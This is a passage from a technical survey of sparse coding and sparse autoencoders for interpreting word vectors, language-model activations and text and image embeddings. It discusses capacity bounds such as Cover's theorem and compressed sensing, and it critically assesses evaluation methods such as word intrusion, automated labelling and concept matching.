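| Code | Change in length | Non-negative | Score of dense vectors | Score of sparse code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | compresses word statistics | yes | 46% | 92% |
| Faruqui and colleagues | 10 or 20 times longer | no | 57% | 71% |
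| The same method, rerun on GloVe | 300 to 1,000 | yes, as described in *SPINE* | 23% | 28% |
| The same method, rerun on word2vec | 300 to 1,000 | yes, as described in *SPINE* | 26% | 42% |
| Subramanian and colleagues, GloVe | 300 to 1,000 | yes | 23% | 68% |
| Subramanian and colleagues, word2vec | 300 to 1,000 | yes | 26% | 75% |

On GloVe vectors, the rerun method gained 5 points and the autoencoder gained 45 at the same length, so length alone clearly doesn't make coordinates readable. Non-negativity doesn't explain the gap either, if the rerun codes were non-negative as Subramanian and colleagues describe them. The remaining explanations are how the autoencoder enforces sparsity and how it was tuned. Subramanian and colleagues chose its settings using an automatic score for how well each coordinate's top words belong together, which is close to what the intrusion test measures. For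 the rerun method, they kept the recommended settings, which Faruqui and colleagues had tuned on word similarity. The comparison therefore somewhat favors the autoencoder.

The penalty itself does seem to matter. When Subramanian and colleagues used an ordinary L1 penalty in the same autoencoder, their automatic score was lower at a given reconstruction error. They point out that the L1 penalty doesn't depend on how zeros are distributed. In a code of two yes-or-no coordinates, the penalty is the same whether one coordinate is zero for every word or each is zero for half of them, although a coordinate that is always zero is useless.

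Length still had some effect. The coordinates became harder to interpret with 500 latents and easier with 2,000 or more, but these longer vectors did much worse on tasks such as classifying text. Subramanian and colleagues gave no intrusion scores for these other lengths. Faruqui and colleagues varied the length of recoded GloVe vectors from 300 to 6,000 but measured only performance on such tasks, which was best at 3,000. A linear classifier may do better with a longer code simply because it has more columns to weight, whether or not those columns are interpretable. The word-vector studies therefore support sparse recoding fairly well but the extra length only weakly.

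A high intrusion score also does not show that attributes are separated. The test uses only the four words with the highest values on a coordinate and ignores the thousands of lower values. It cannot detect an attribute that appears on several coordinates. Among the strongest latents for "mathematics" in the GloVe version of the autoencoder, one has the top words "sciences, honorary, faculty, chemistry, bachelor" and another has "university, professor, graduate, degree, bachelor". A judge could easily spot an intruder added to either list, yet both latents seem to be about academic degrees.

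Subramanian and colleagues mention the extreme case of a code with as many latents as there are words, where each word could have its own latent. Every latent would be perfectly clear, but the code would no longer record that "algebra" and "geometry" have anything in common.

### Words with several senses

The latents for "remote" show a more useful separation, between the sense in "remote village" and the sense in "remote control". The original vector covers both. In the word2vec version, one latent's top words are "villages, hamlet, villagers", and another's are "button, buttons, click, password, keyboard".

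Arora and colleagues (2018) offered an explanation for why this can work. They argued that the vector of an ambiguous word is close to a weighted sum of the vectors its separate senses would have had. Take "tie", which can be a piece of clothing or a drawn match. Word vectors reflect the words that appear nearby, so the simplest possible vector for "tie" is the average of all its contexts. If 70% of its occurrences are about clothing and 30% about matches, this average is exactly

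$$v_{\text{tie}} = 0.7\,v_{\text{clothing}} + 0.3\,v_{\text{match}}$$

where each vector on the right is the average context of one sense. GloVe doesn't compute a plain average, so for its vectors the relation needs a separate argument and holds only approximately, with weights that need not equal the frequencies.

A vector can be split into a sum in many ways. If clothing is (1, 0), match is (0, 1) and "tie" is (0.7, 0.3), then "tie" is 0.7 of clothing plus 0.3 of match, but it is also the sum of (0.4, 0.3) and (0.3, 0), and of infinitely many other pairs. Other words narrow the choice. "Trousers" and "blouse" lie near (1, 0), and "equaliser" lies near (0, 1), so a dictionary that contains those two directions can rebuild all of these words' vectors with few coefficients. Sparse coding finds such directions because it has to use the same dictionary for every word.

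This also limits how wide the dictionary should be. A wide enough dictionary could include a direction for (0.7, 0.3) itself and rebuild "tie" with one coefficient instead of two, which would be sparser but leave the senses mixed. Arora and colleagues used about 2,000 directions, which they called discourse atoms because each one stands for something a text can be about. A typical word vector has only a few hundred dimensions, but a vocabulary has far more than 2,000 words. Most atoms therefore have to serve many words, so they tend to represent shared topics rather than individual words.

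To check the senses, they used a test modelled on a police lineup, where the task is to pick out a word's real senses from a mix that includes senses of other words. Klindt and colleagues list the result as an improvement in interpretability. The lineup is closer to a test of separation than word intrusion is, because the correct answers come from outside the code. A latent with four obviously related top words would still fail if its topic was unrelated to the word being tested. However, senses differ mainly in topic, and a text's topic strongly affects which words it contains. Success with "tie" therefore doesn't show that the method would separate tense from sentiment, both of which can vary within a single topic.

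### From word vectors to language models

GloVe and word2vec give each word one vector, however many senses it has. A transformer computes a new vector for every occurrence, so "tie" in a match report and "tie" in a clothes catalogue get different vectors. These vectors still mix many other properties of the word and its surroundings, and the sparse coding used on word vectors carried over to them with little change. Yun and colleagues (2021) applied it to BERT, an early transformer language model, using one dictionary for all its layers. According to Klindt and colleagues, different meanings were more distinct in the later layers. Some directions responded to repetition in the text, which a fixed vector for a single word cannot record.

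In 2023, two groups trained sparse autoencoders on language-model activations. Cunningham and colleagues used small language models. Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, used a one-layer transformer and expanded the activations of its 512 neurons into thousands of latents. Sparse autoencoders don't need a separate search for each input. This matters more for language models, which produce a new vector for every token they read, than it did for Subramanian and colleagues, who had only 17,000 words to encode.

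It was unclear whether the method would work on a model in public use. Eight months after the one-layer study, Templeton and colleagues applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and another to transport infrastructure such as tunnels and train lines. Many latents responded to the same concept in several languages, and some also responded to pictures of it, although the autoencoders had been trained on text alone. Anthropic didn't publish the model's size, so the expansion factor isn't public.

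Asking three people about each latent is impractical when there are millions of them, so Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, compare a latent's description with the text on which it fired and rate the match from 0 to 3. They used this rating at many levels of activation, not just the highest, which avoids one weakness of the intrusion test. But they had picked the rated latents for their straightforward interpretations, so the ratings don't describe the typical latent.

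Their results clarify the role of width more than the word-vector studies did. The dictionary size needed for a concept to get its own latent appeared to depend systematically on how often the concept occurs.

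## How many dimensions it takes to read out a million features

A broader argument for longer codes is that data become easier to separate in more dimensions. People who make this argument often cite a 1965 theorem by the information theorist Thomas Cover, which counts the ways of labelling a set of points that a linear classifier can reproduce.

### Cover's theorem

Take $p$ points in $N$ dimensions and label each one yes or no, which gives $2^p$ possible labellings. A labelling is separable if some flat boundary through the origin has all the yes points on one side and all the no points on the other. The number of separable labellings is

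$$C(p,N) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\binom{p-1}{i}$$

where $\binom{p-1}{i}$ is the number of ways to choose $i$ items from $p-1$. Four points have 16 labellings. In two dimensions, 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of them are separable. In three dimensions the number is 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14, and in four dimensions it is 2 × (1 + 3 + 3 + 1) = 16, which is all of them.

The 8 can be checked by rotating the boundary, which in a plane is a line through the origin. In a full turn, the line crosses each of the four points twice, and each crossing changes the labelling. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof of the general case that adds one point at a time. For each separable labelling of the existing points, if a separating boundary can pass through the new point, a tiny shift puts that point on either side, so one labelling becomes two. Otherwise the new point can take only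 one label. A boundary that has to pass through a given point has one fewer dimension to move in, so $C(p+1,N) = C(p,N) + C(p,N-1)$. In three dimensions, for example, three points have 8 separable labellings, and six of these allow a boundary through a fourth point, so four points have 14. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, credits the count to several earlier authors, although the theorem is named after him.

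The formula holds only for points in general position, where any $N$ or fewer of them are linearly independent. Extra dimensions also have to come from a non-linear function of the original ones. Suppose a sentence has two coordinates, $x_1$ for past tense and $x_2$ for positive sentiment, each 0 or 1. A third coordinate, always 1, acts as a threshold. The four kinds of sentence are then (0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1). The two labellings that fail separate sentences with exactly one attribute from sentences with both or neither. They fail because (1, 0, 1) + (0, 1, 1) = (0, 0, 1) + (1, 1, 1). Any weighted sum of the coordinates has the same total on both sides, so it can't be positive for both sentences on one side and negative for both on the other.

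Adding $x_1 + x_2$ as a fourth coordinate does not help, because it obeys the same equation, as would any other linear function of the coordinates. The product $x_1x_2$ does not obey the equation, since it is 1 for only one of the four sentences. With this product added, the score $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2 - 0.5$ is positive exactly when one attribute is present without the other. Mehlig (2019), in *Artificial Neural Networks*, solves the same problem without adding a dimension, by replacing $x_1$ with $(x_2 - x_1)^2$. The right non-linear function can therefore make up for a missing dimension.

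An SAE's encoder is non-linear, so a linear classifier trained on its latents may separate attributes that no linear classifier on the embedding could. Only latents that vary across the data contribute to this gain, so latents that never fire do not help.

Points can also be linearly separable by chance. Cover showed that a random labelling of $2N$ points in $N$ dimensions is separable with probability one half, and when $N$ is large, the probability falls sharply around $2N$ points. In 300 dimensions, a random labelling is almost certainly separable for 500 points, but the probability is 50% for 600 and less than one in 10,000 for 700. A probe's perfect fit to 500 labelled sentences in 300 dimensions is therefore no evidence that the embedding encodes the attribute. An SAE that widens the embedding to 3,000 dimensions could increase tenfold the number of points that a classifier can fit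 by chance.

Cover also calculated how often such a fit leaves the label of a new point undetermined. Suppose 600 randomly labelled points in 300 dimensions are separable. By his formula, about 94% of new points could still get either label, depending on which separating boundary one picks. With 1,200 such points, this falls to about a third. Real attributes are far from random, so probes usually do much better, but they need testing on sentences outside the training set.

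### Expansion recoding in brains

Neuroscientists have used the same argument to explain expansion recoding, in which a small group of neurons feeds a much larger one. In the fruit fly's mushroom body, where the fly forms memories of smells, projection neurons pass signals from 51 input channels to about 2,000 Kenyon cells. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* (Parnas, Manoim and Lin, 2024) cites experiments in which an odour activated 59% of projection neurons on average but only 6% of Kenyon cells. Reward or punishment then weakens the connections from the active Kenyon cells to a few output neurons, which amounts to drawing a flat boundary between good and bad odours. Flies become worse at telling similar odours apart when experimenters remove the inhibition that keeps Kenyon cells mostly silent.

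Adding neurons helps a classifier only if the neurons respond differently from one another. *Sparse synaptic connectivity is required for decorrelation and pattern separation* (Cayco-Gajic, Clopath and Silver, 2017) models a small piece of the cerebellum with about 180 inputs and 480 granule cells. When each granule cell received two to five inputs, a linear classifier learned to sort activity patterns into random classes up to eight times faster from the granule cells than from the raw inputs. With sixteen inputs per cell, it could learn more slowly than from the raw inputs, because cells that share many inputs behave alike. The size of the expansion and the correlations between cells mattered more than how sparse the activity was.

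These circuits help a readout that combines many cells, but they don't give each property of an odour its own cell. Parnas and colleagues point out that a code with one cell per odour could represent only as many odours as there are cells, and would miss an odour whenever its cell failed to respond. Some overlap is also useful because it lets a fly treat similar odours alike.

### Storing a feature and reading it back

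Cover's theorem is about arbitrary labels on a limited number of points. Under superposition, the reader has to recover the features from their sum, in whatever combination they occur. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims for this purpose. Linear representation is the familiar weighted sum,

$$x = \sum_j z_j\,a_j$$

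where $z_j$ is the amount of feature $j$ and $a_j$ is its direction. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe $b_i$ for which $b_i \cdot x$ is within some tolerance $\varepsilon$ of $z_i$, as long as no more than $k$ features are active. Elhage and colleagues, among others, treated the two claims as equivalent.

Putting the sum into the probe shows what accessibility requires:

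$$b_i \cdot x = z_i\,(b_i \cdot a_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j\,(b_i \cdot a_j)$$

The product $b_i \cdot a_i$ of a feature's probe and its direction has to be close to 1, and every other $b_i \cdot a_j$ has to be small. The feature directions needn't be perpendicular. Garg and colleagues construct an extreme case from nearly perpendicular unit vectors $c_i$ and two more such vectors, $u$ and $v$. They set $a_i = c_i + 3u$ and $b_i = c_i + 3v$. Any two feature directions then have a cosine of about 0.9, while each probe has a cosine of only about 0.1 with its own feature's direction. The readouts still work because $u$ and $v$ are nearly perpendicular to each other and to every $c_i$, so $b_i \cdot a_j$ is close to $c_i \cdot c_j$.

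A high cosine between the directions of two attributes is therefore weak evidence that they are hard to read separately. The construction also shows how an SAE's encoder row and decoder column can differ for the same latent without either being wrong. However, the construction requires long vectors, with a length of about 3.2 here. If all directions and probes have length 1 and the tolerance is small, each probe must nearly match its feature's direction, and the directions of different features must be nearly perpendicular.

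### Recovering features by search

A reader that isn't limited to weighted sums can work with fewer dimensions. Compressed sensing studies how to recover a long, sparse list of numbers from a small number of weighted sums. A standard method, described earlier, is to pick the code with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. In the example with tense, formality and sentiment in two dimensions, this method recovered the code correctly for a sentence with one attribute but not for a sentence with two.

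A sufficient condition for success is the restricted isometry property. A dictionary $W$ has this property for codes with up to $s$ active features if, for some $\delta$ below 1, every such code $h$ satisfies

$$(1-\delta)\,\|h\|^2 \le \|Wh\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\,\|h\|^2$$

This means that multiplying by $W$ roughly preserves the length of a sparse code. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) explain why codes with $k$ active features require the property for $s = 2k$. Two such codes can differ in up to $2k$ entries. If two different codes gave the same embedding, $W$ would map their difference to zero, which the left-hand inequality rules out. The search for the smallest sum needs a stricter limit on $\delta$, and $\delta$ below about 0.41 is enough.

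The two-dimensional example fails this test when each sentence has two attributes. With one attribute per sentence, the closest pair is sentiment and formality, which overlap by 0.8. Their difference has a squared length of 2 in the code and 0.4 in the embedding, so $\delta$ is 0.8 and the two remain distinguishable. With two attributes per sentence, the property has to hold for combinations of all three directions, but 0.6 of tense plus 0.8 of formality minus 1 of sentiment has length zero, so some pairs of codes give identical embeddings.

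Random directions have the property with high probability once the number of dimensions $d$ exceeds a constant times $k\ln(m/k)$, where $m$ is the number of features. A trained network's directions aren't random, so for real embeddings the property is an assumption.

### The price of linear readout

Garg and colleagues prove that a linear reader needs only about $k^2\log m$ dimensions, up to a constant that depends on the tolerance. Their construction uses the same unit vectors as directions and as probes, with every overlap below $\varepsilon/k$. If no feature has a strength above 1, the $k$ active features add less than $k \times \varepsilon/k = \varepsilon$ of interference. A high-dimensional space has room for so many nearly perpendicular directions that features can be read linearly even with a great deal of superposition, as long as few are active.

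They also prove that no choice of directions and probes does much better, because a linear reader needs at least about $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$ dimensions, up to a constant. The proof puts the products $b_i \cdot a_j$ into an $m \times m$ matrix, whose rank (its number of independent rows) is at most $d$. But a matrix with values near 1 on the diagonal and tiny values elsewhere must have a high rank. If $d$ is too small, every sizeable group of features therefore contains a pair that interferes by more than $\varepsilon/k$. A counting argument then shows that at least $2k$ other features disturb some single probe by this much. At least $k$ of these disturbances have the same sign, so an input with $k$ of those features active makes the readout wrong by more than $\varepsilon$.

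Barin-Pacela and colleagues give the example of a million features, 100 of them active at once. With all constants set to one, non-linear recovery needs 100 × ln(10,000), or about 920 dimensions, and linear recovery needs about 20,000. A typical language model's layer has 4,096 dimensions. On these figures, a network could store features that a non-linear search could recover but a linear probe could not.

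The figure of 20,000 is only a rough guide. The lower bound applies only when the tolerance is above $\sqrt{5}\,k^{3/2}/\sqrt{m}$. For a million features and a tolerance of 0.5, that allows at most 36 active features, so the theorem doesn't cover this example. Constants also matter. With the constants that Garg and colleagues give for random vectors, their construction needs about 2.2 million dimensions for this example, more than the one million needed to give every feature its own dimension.

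### Worst case and typical case

The quadratic growth comes from requiring the readout to work for every possible set of active features, including the one where all the interference has the same sign. In September 2026, Vompa replied that a weaker guarantee fits networks better. It concerns how likely the readout is to succeed for one fixed set of $k$ active features when all the feature directions are drawn at random.

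The overlap of two random directions is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ and is equally likely to be positive or negative. Interference from $k$ features therefore mostly cancels, and its typical size is about $\sqrt{k/d}$ instead of $k/\sqrt{d}$. Vompa shows that the chance of any of the $m$ readouts being off by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $2m\,e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2k}$. Keeping this below a failure probability $\delta_{\text{fail}}$ requires

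$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2m}{\delta_{\text{fail}}}$$

if there is no noise. The number of dimensions now grows in proportion to $k\log m$. For a million features, 100 active, a tolerance of 0.5 and a failure probability of 1%, the bound is 800 × 19.1, or about 15,300 dimensions.

The difference between 15,300 and 20,000 doesn't measure the saving, because only the 15,300 includes its constants. The table shows figures with and without constants where the constants are available.

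| Readout | Active sets covered | Formula | Constants set to one | Actual constants, tolerance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-linear search | all | $k\ln(m/k)$ | 920 | not given |
| Linear, lower bound | all | $(k^2/\ln k)\ln(m/k)$ | 20,000 | not given |
| Linear, upper bound | all | $k^2\ln m$ | 138,000 | 2.2 million |
| Linear, random directions | one fixed set, 99% success | $k\ln m$ | 1,400 | 15,300 |

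The 15,300 dimensions are sufficient but not necessary. The figure for the same target falls to about 13,000 if the interference is treated as normally distributed, as Vompa does to estimate failure rates. The target is strict because a single wrong readout among a million counts as a failure.

Under the same approximation, if all 100 active features have strength 1 in 4,096 dimensions, the interference at each readout has a standard deviation of about 0.16. A threshold of 0.5 lets through almost all the active features but also about 690 absent ones. Raising the threshold to 0.7 lets through only about 4 absent features and misses about 3 of the 100 active ones. A linear readout with a well-chosen threshold is therefore mostly right with far fewer than the 15,300 dimensions needed for the guarantee. It is less useful when strengths vary, because a feature at strength 0.5 would pass the higher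 threshold only about one time in ten.

These calculations depend on the directions being random, and Vompa concedes that the connection to language models is speculative. A trained network has a single set of directions, and related features tend to overlap and to be active together, so their interference may not cancel. That interference can also help, as it did with "Beatles".

### What one latent can separate

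A ReLU latent activates on embeddings that lie on one side of a flat boundary, a region called a half-space, and a linear probe divides the space in the same way. One latent can therefore separate an attribute only if a linear probe on the original embedding could. A wider SAE has more half-spaces, but a linear probe could already represent each of them.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for this. It treats an attribute as the set of embeddings that have it. The convex hull of a set consists of all weighted averages of its points. One latent can separate the attribute if and only if the convex hull of the embeddings with it doesn't touch the convex hull of those without it. This is because the latent's score for a weighted average of embeddings is the same weighted average of their scores,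 so if every embedding without the attribute scores zero or below, every weighted average of them does too.

This can go wrong, for example, in a three-dimensional embedding with past tense, positive sentiment and formality along its axes, where being a question adds (0.58, 0.58, 0.58), a vector of length 1. Suppose no sentence has more than two of these four attributes. Sentences with two of the first three are at (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), which average to (0.67, 0.67, 0.67). A sentence with none of the attributes is at (0, 0, 0). A question with no other attribute is at (0.58, 0.58, 0.58), on the line between that average and (0, 0, 0), so it is inside the convex hull of the sentences that aren't questions. No single ReLU latent can therefore detect questions without error, whatever its weights and however wide the SAE.

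Garg and colleagues show that the same lower bound on dimensions applies when the readout includes an activation function. Suppose a readout adds a bias, applies an increasing function, and is positive exactly when a feature is present. An increasing function preserves the order of scores, so a threshold on the linear score would already separate inputs with the feature from those without it. A threshold did help in the earlier toy example with one attribute at a time, but it doesn't change how the number of dimensions needed grows with the number of active features.

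TopK latents are a partial exception. Zhang and colleagues note that competition from other latents can remove part of a latent's half-space and leave a region of a different shape. In the earlier example of sentences with exactly one of two attributes, let $t = x_1 + x_2$ be the number of attributes present, and suppose three latents with scores 0.5, $t - 1$ and $1 - t$ compete for one active place. The latent with the constant score wins only when $t = 1$, so it picks out exactly the sentences that no linear probe could separate from the rest.

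### Combining latents

A group of ReLU latents can separate attributes that a single latent can't. Zhang and colleagues consider the embeddings that activate every latent in a group, which are those in an intersection of half-spaces. Some group can separate an attribute if and only if the convex hull of the embeddings with the attribute contains no embedding without it, and no point that embeddings without it approach arbitrarily closely. The convex hulls of the two sets may overlap, which a single latent doesn't allow.

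Questions pass this test because every question in the example has at least 0.58 in all three coordinates, while every other sentence has a zero in at least one. If three latents each fire when a different coordinate exceeds 0.3, all three fire together only for questions. But each latent also fires for one other attribute, so someone inspecting them one at a time would find only mixed latents.

An intersection can't isolate an attribute whose examples lie on both sides of the non-examples. Suppose sentiment runs from −1 to 1 and the attribute is strong feeling of either kind. Any intersection that includes both extremes also includes the neutral sentences between them. An SAE could have one latent for strongly positive sentences and another for strongly negative ones, and a linear classifier trained on the code could add the two. Cover's theorem gives reason to expect this kind of gain from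 a wider non-linear code, but the classifier needs labels to learn which latents to combine.

A wider code has many more possible groups of latents. A code with 1,000 latents has 499,500 pairs, although many of these pairs may never be active together. Zhang and colleagues prove that suitable latents can exist, but not that training will find them.

### Searching input by input

The sparse search from compressed sensing finds the correct code for every sentence in the question example, without using groups. For a question with no other attribute, the correct code has a sum of 1, while building the same embedding from tense, sentiment and formality requires 0.58 of each, for a sum of about 1.73. For a positive sentence in the past tense, (1, 1, 0), the correct code has a sum of 2, and every code that includes some amount of question has a larger sum.

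An ordinary SAE encoder can't do this, because it computes each latent's score once, without revising it based on the others. Vompa tested an SAE that does revise its scores. It starts from an ordinary TopK code. In each round, it subtracts the reconstruction from the embedding, scores the remainder and adjusts the latents. A round takes about as much computation as the ordinary SAE's full pass. On activations of CLIP, a model that embeds images and text, sixteen rounds raised the explained variance from 70% to 76%.

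On Qwen3-4B, a language model, the explained variance was already 99.9% and stayed there. Replacing the model's activations with the reconstruction harmed its predictions more after sixteen rounds than after none. An alternative design that picks one latent at a time and subtracts its contribution before picking the next cut this harm by more than half. Vompa attributes this to a few very large activations in language models, which are best removed first. These tests measured reconstruction and the models' predictions, so they don't show whether named attributes ended up in separate latents.

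All the bounds in this section also assume the feature directions are known, whereas an SAE has to find them without labels. A single ReLU latent can't draw any boundary that a probe couldn't, so its main advantage is that it may draw one nobody had thought to label. Barin-Pacela and colleagues distinguish finding the dictionary of feature directions from recovering a sparse code when the dictionary is known. The restricted isometry property makes each sparse code unique once the dictionary is correct, but finding the dictionary requires data in which features are sparse and appear in sufficiently varied combinations.

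## Decomposing the embeddings of scientific abstracts and photographs

An SAE trained on embeddings gets one vector for a whole text or picture, rather than one per token as it would inside a language model, so its latents have to describe whole documents. O'Neill and colleagues ran the first large test of this kind, on 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 machine-learning abstracts. They used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small to turn each abstract into 1,536 numbers and trained a separate SAE for each subject.

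The three main SAEs had 3,072 latents with 16 active, 6,144 with 32 active, and 9,216 with 64 active. The smallest reconstructed about 77% of the variance and the largest about 88%. Most of that gain came from activating more latents rather than adding more. On astronomy, going from 3,072 to 12,288 latents with 16 active raised the variance reconstructed from 77% to 80%. Keeping 3,072 latents and activating 64 of them raised it to 86%.

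### Naming the latents

O'Neill and colleagues gave GPT-4o the five abstracts that activated a latent most strongly, along with some that didn't activate it, and asked for a label of at most eight words. They then gave GPT-4o-mini the label and six more abstracts, one at a time, three of which activated the latent. GPT-4o-mini rated its confidence that each abstract activated the latent, from −1 to 1, and the latent's score was the correlation between these ratings and whether the abstracts did activate it. Median scores ranged from 0.85 to 0.98 for astronomy and from 0.65 to 0.71 for machine learning, and were higher for smaller SAEs. Most of the published examples respond to topics, such as the cosmic microwave background, but one responds to papers that refute a theory, whatever the theory is about.

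*Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure*, a workshop paper on the same kind of SAE, reports higher scores than those for SAEs on language-model activations. This is plausible because the topic of an abstract is probably easier to name than what a model encodes at a single token.

The test is lenient, though, because the three inactive abstracts were random. Most of them were about something else entirely, so a label that was much too broad could still score well. The test can also miss a wrong label. One latent labeled "Gibbs Sampling and Variants" scored above 0.99, but it may just respond to the name Gibbs, since one of its three top abstracts is about a "Gibbs algorithm" and another is about pruning networks with "Gibbs distributions".

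Comparing the astronomy and machine-learning SAEs gives a stronger reason for caution about the labels. O'Neill and colleagues found ten pairs of latents, one from each SAE, whose directions were almost identical (cosine above 0.95) but whose labels had little to do with each other. In one pair, the astronomy latent was labelled "Substructure in dark matter and galaxies" and the machine-learning latent "Subgraphs and their representations". The shared direction may encode something vaguer, perhaps only the wording, in which case the label depends on which collection GPT-4o saw.

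### Families of latents

Some latents form what O'Neill and colleagues call a feature family, with one general parent and several more specific children. To find families, they counted how often two latents were active on the same abstract and divided by how often one of them was active. Suppose a machine-learning latent is active on 1,000 astronomy abstracts, a Gaussian-process latent on 100, and both on 80. The overlap is 80% of the rarer latent's abstracts, above the 10% required for a link. They kept the strongest links that formed no loops and pointed each one from the more common latent to the rarer one.

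The astronomy SAE has a machine-learning family that includes deep learning, transformers, Gaussian processes and regression. In the smallest astronomy SAE, the median family had six members, and parents were active with their children about 11 times as often as the children were with one another. Part of that ratio comes from frequency alone, because common latents overlap more with any other latent than rare ones do. For machine-learning abstracts, the ratio was only 1.2 to 3.5. Depending on the SAE, 23–41% of latents belonged to a family with good label scores, and the worst families looked spurious.

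Because latents form families, an attribute may not correspond to just one latent. A paper about Gaussian processes activates both the parent latent for machine learning and the child latent for Gaussian processes, so someone who wants to remove machine learning from a search has to decide which latents to change.

### Steering a search

Changing a latent by an amount $\delta$ and decoding the result gives

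$$\hat{x}' = \hat{x} + \delta\,w_i$$

where $w_i$ is the latent's decoder direction. Steering therefore amounts to adding a fixed vector to the query's embedding, and the SAE's contribution is to supply that vector without labels.

O'Neill and colleagues tested this on 50 real queries per subject. For each query, they set one active latent to zero, raised an unrelated inactive one, and retrieved the ten closest papers. A language model compared these papers with the original results and picked, from five options, the concepts that had gone up or down. As a baseline, another model rewrote the query's text to make the same change. When the edited query had a cosine of 0.75 with the original, steering was about 20% more accurate than rewriting. Adjusting a whole family was about as accurate as adjusting one latent, but it beat rewriting only when the aim was to reduce a concept.

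The baseline does not show whether an SAE is needed, because a direction computed from a few labelled abstracts might have worked as well. O'Neill and colleagues also found that strong edits activated correlated latents. Interference would explain this, because adding one latent's direction also raises the scores of other latents whose directions overlap with it. They tried to avoid this by searching for a code that would keep its intended values after decoding and re-encoding. The search helped when they switched a latent on but not when they switched one off.

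*Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) steers searches by setting latents to zero. Its SAE was trained on 3.8 million Wikipedia sentences and re-encodes embeddings from E5, a sentence-embedding model. For a query about updated safety guidelines for operators of heavy machinery, zeroing an "industrial safety" latent moved the top result to ninth place and brought up sentences about regulations in general. For a query about a long-jump record at the Olympic trials, zeroing a "jumping activities" latent brought up records in other sports, but a sentence about the long jumper Mike Powell stayed in fourth place, and its similarity to the query rose slightly, from 0.8445 to 0.8495. The paper shows only a few selected cases like these, with no control in which the SAE reconstructs the query without zeroing any latents.

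### Are near-orthogonal directions evidence of separation?

The E5 study's main quantitative argument for disentanglement is that its decoder directions are close to orthogonal. The study reasons that separate concepts should have directions at right angles, and it averages the absolute cosine over all pairs of directions. The average is 0.0408 for the SAE with 12,288 latents, which the study calls remarkably low and treats as confirmation that the directions are independent rather than redundant.

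Random directions are closer to orthogonal. The mean absolute cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$, or 0.025 for 1,024 dimensions.

| Latents | Variance explained | Mean absolute cosine | Relative to random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 91.4% | 0.0371 | 1.5 times |
| 8,192 | 92.1% | 0.0389 | 1.6 times |
| 12,288 | 92.6% | 0.0408 | 1.6 times |

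An SAE with an untrained random decoder would therefore score better on this test than any of the three trained ones. Some overlap is expected, since related concepts may well have related directions. But the low average is a property of high-dimensional spaces and is almost no evidence of what training achieved.

Redundancy also barely changes the average. The widest SAE has about 75 million pairs of directions. If its latents consisted of 6,144 random directions, each appearing twice, half the dictionary would be redundant, but the average would rise by only 0.00008.

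Angles between latents also don't show whether each latent has a single meaning. One latent in the E5 study responds to the football club Ajax, a ship called HMS Ajax and the hero of the Trojan War. The top sentences for another are about a translation program called Rosetta and a school called Rosemont. Such latents could be orthogonal to all the others and still mix unrelated things, like the Gibbs latent.

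### Matching latents to human labels

A better test uses attributes that people have labelled. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used two labelled collections of photographs in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. CUB contains birds with labels for 312 attributes, such as throat colour, and COCO contains everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. They embedded the photographs with CLIP and with DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, and trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents. Most of the SAEs had an average of 32 active latents per image.

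For one-to-one matching, they gave each attribute the latent with the highest F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where the precision $P$ is the share of the latent's active images that have the attribute, and the recall $R$ is the share of images with the attribute that activate the latent. If 100 birds have a striped breast and a latent is active on exactly 50 of them, $P$ is 1, $R$ is 0.5 and the score is 0.67. A second latent that covers the other 50 gets the same score. Many-to-one matching can combine them for a perfect score. It picks one latent, removes the images that the latent covers, looks for the best latent for the remainder, and so on up to a limit, normally three. It then predicts the attribute whenever any latent in the group is active.

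Groups of latents matched the labels better than single latents for every type of SAE and on both collections. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 latents per attribute in one SAE trained on birds, half of the attributes used five or fewer. Because a larger SAE is more likely to match labels by chance, they subtracted the F1 score of an untrained SAE of the same size. On COCO, one type of SAE scored 0.34 above its untrained counterpart with 256 latents and 0.40 above with 2,048. All the SAEs scored well below linear probes on the original embeddings, so individual latents and small groups failed to capture much of the labelled information in the embeddings.

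Making the SAEs wider did not reliably help. On CLIP embeddings of birds, two of the four types of SAE matched best at 512 and 256 latents, both fewer than the number of dimensions in the embedding. Overfitting may explain this, since the error of those two types on held-out birds rose as they got wider. A third type kept improving up to 2,048 latents.

Some mismatches come from the labels themselves. Klotz and colleagues give the hypothetical example of "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" sharing one latent for yellow, with other latents for the body parts. Separating colour from position in this way is arguably cleaner, but no single latent would then match "yellow head". The code could also lose information, because a bird with a yellow head and a red throat would activate the same latents (yellow, red, head and throat) as one with a red head and a yellow throat.

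Many-to-one matching, which Klotz and colleagues present as a way to accommodate such shared latents, does not fit them because it counts an attribute as present if any latent in the group is active. A group of "yellow" and "head" would therefore also match a red head. Recognising a yellow head would require both latents to be active together, as with the groups of half-spaces described earlier. Consistent with this, three of the four photographs that most strongly activated the latents for "orange upperparts" showed birds that were orange underneath.

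### Changing one attribute in the photograph

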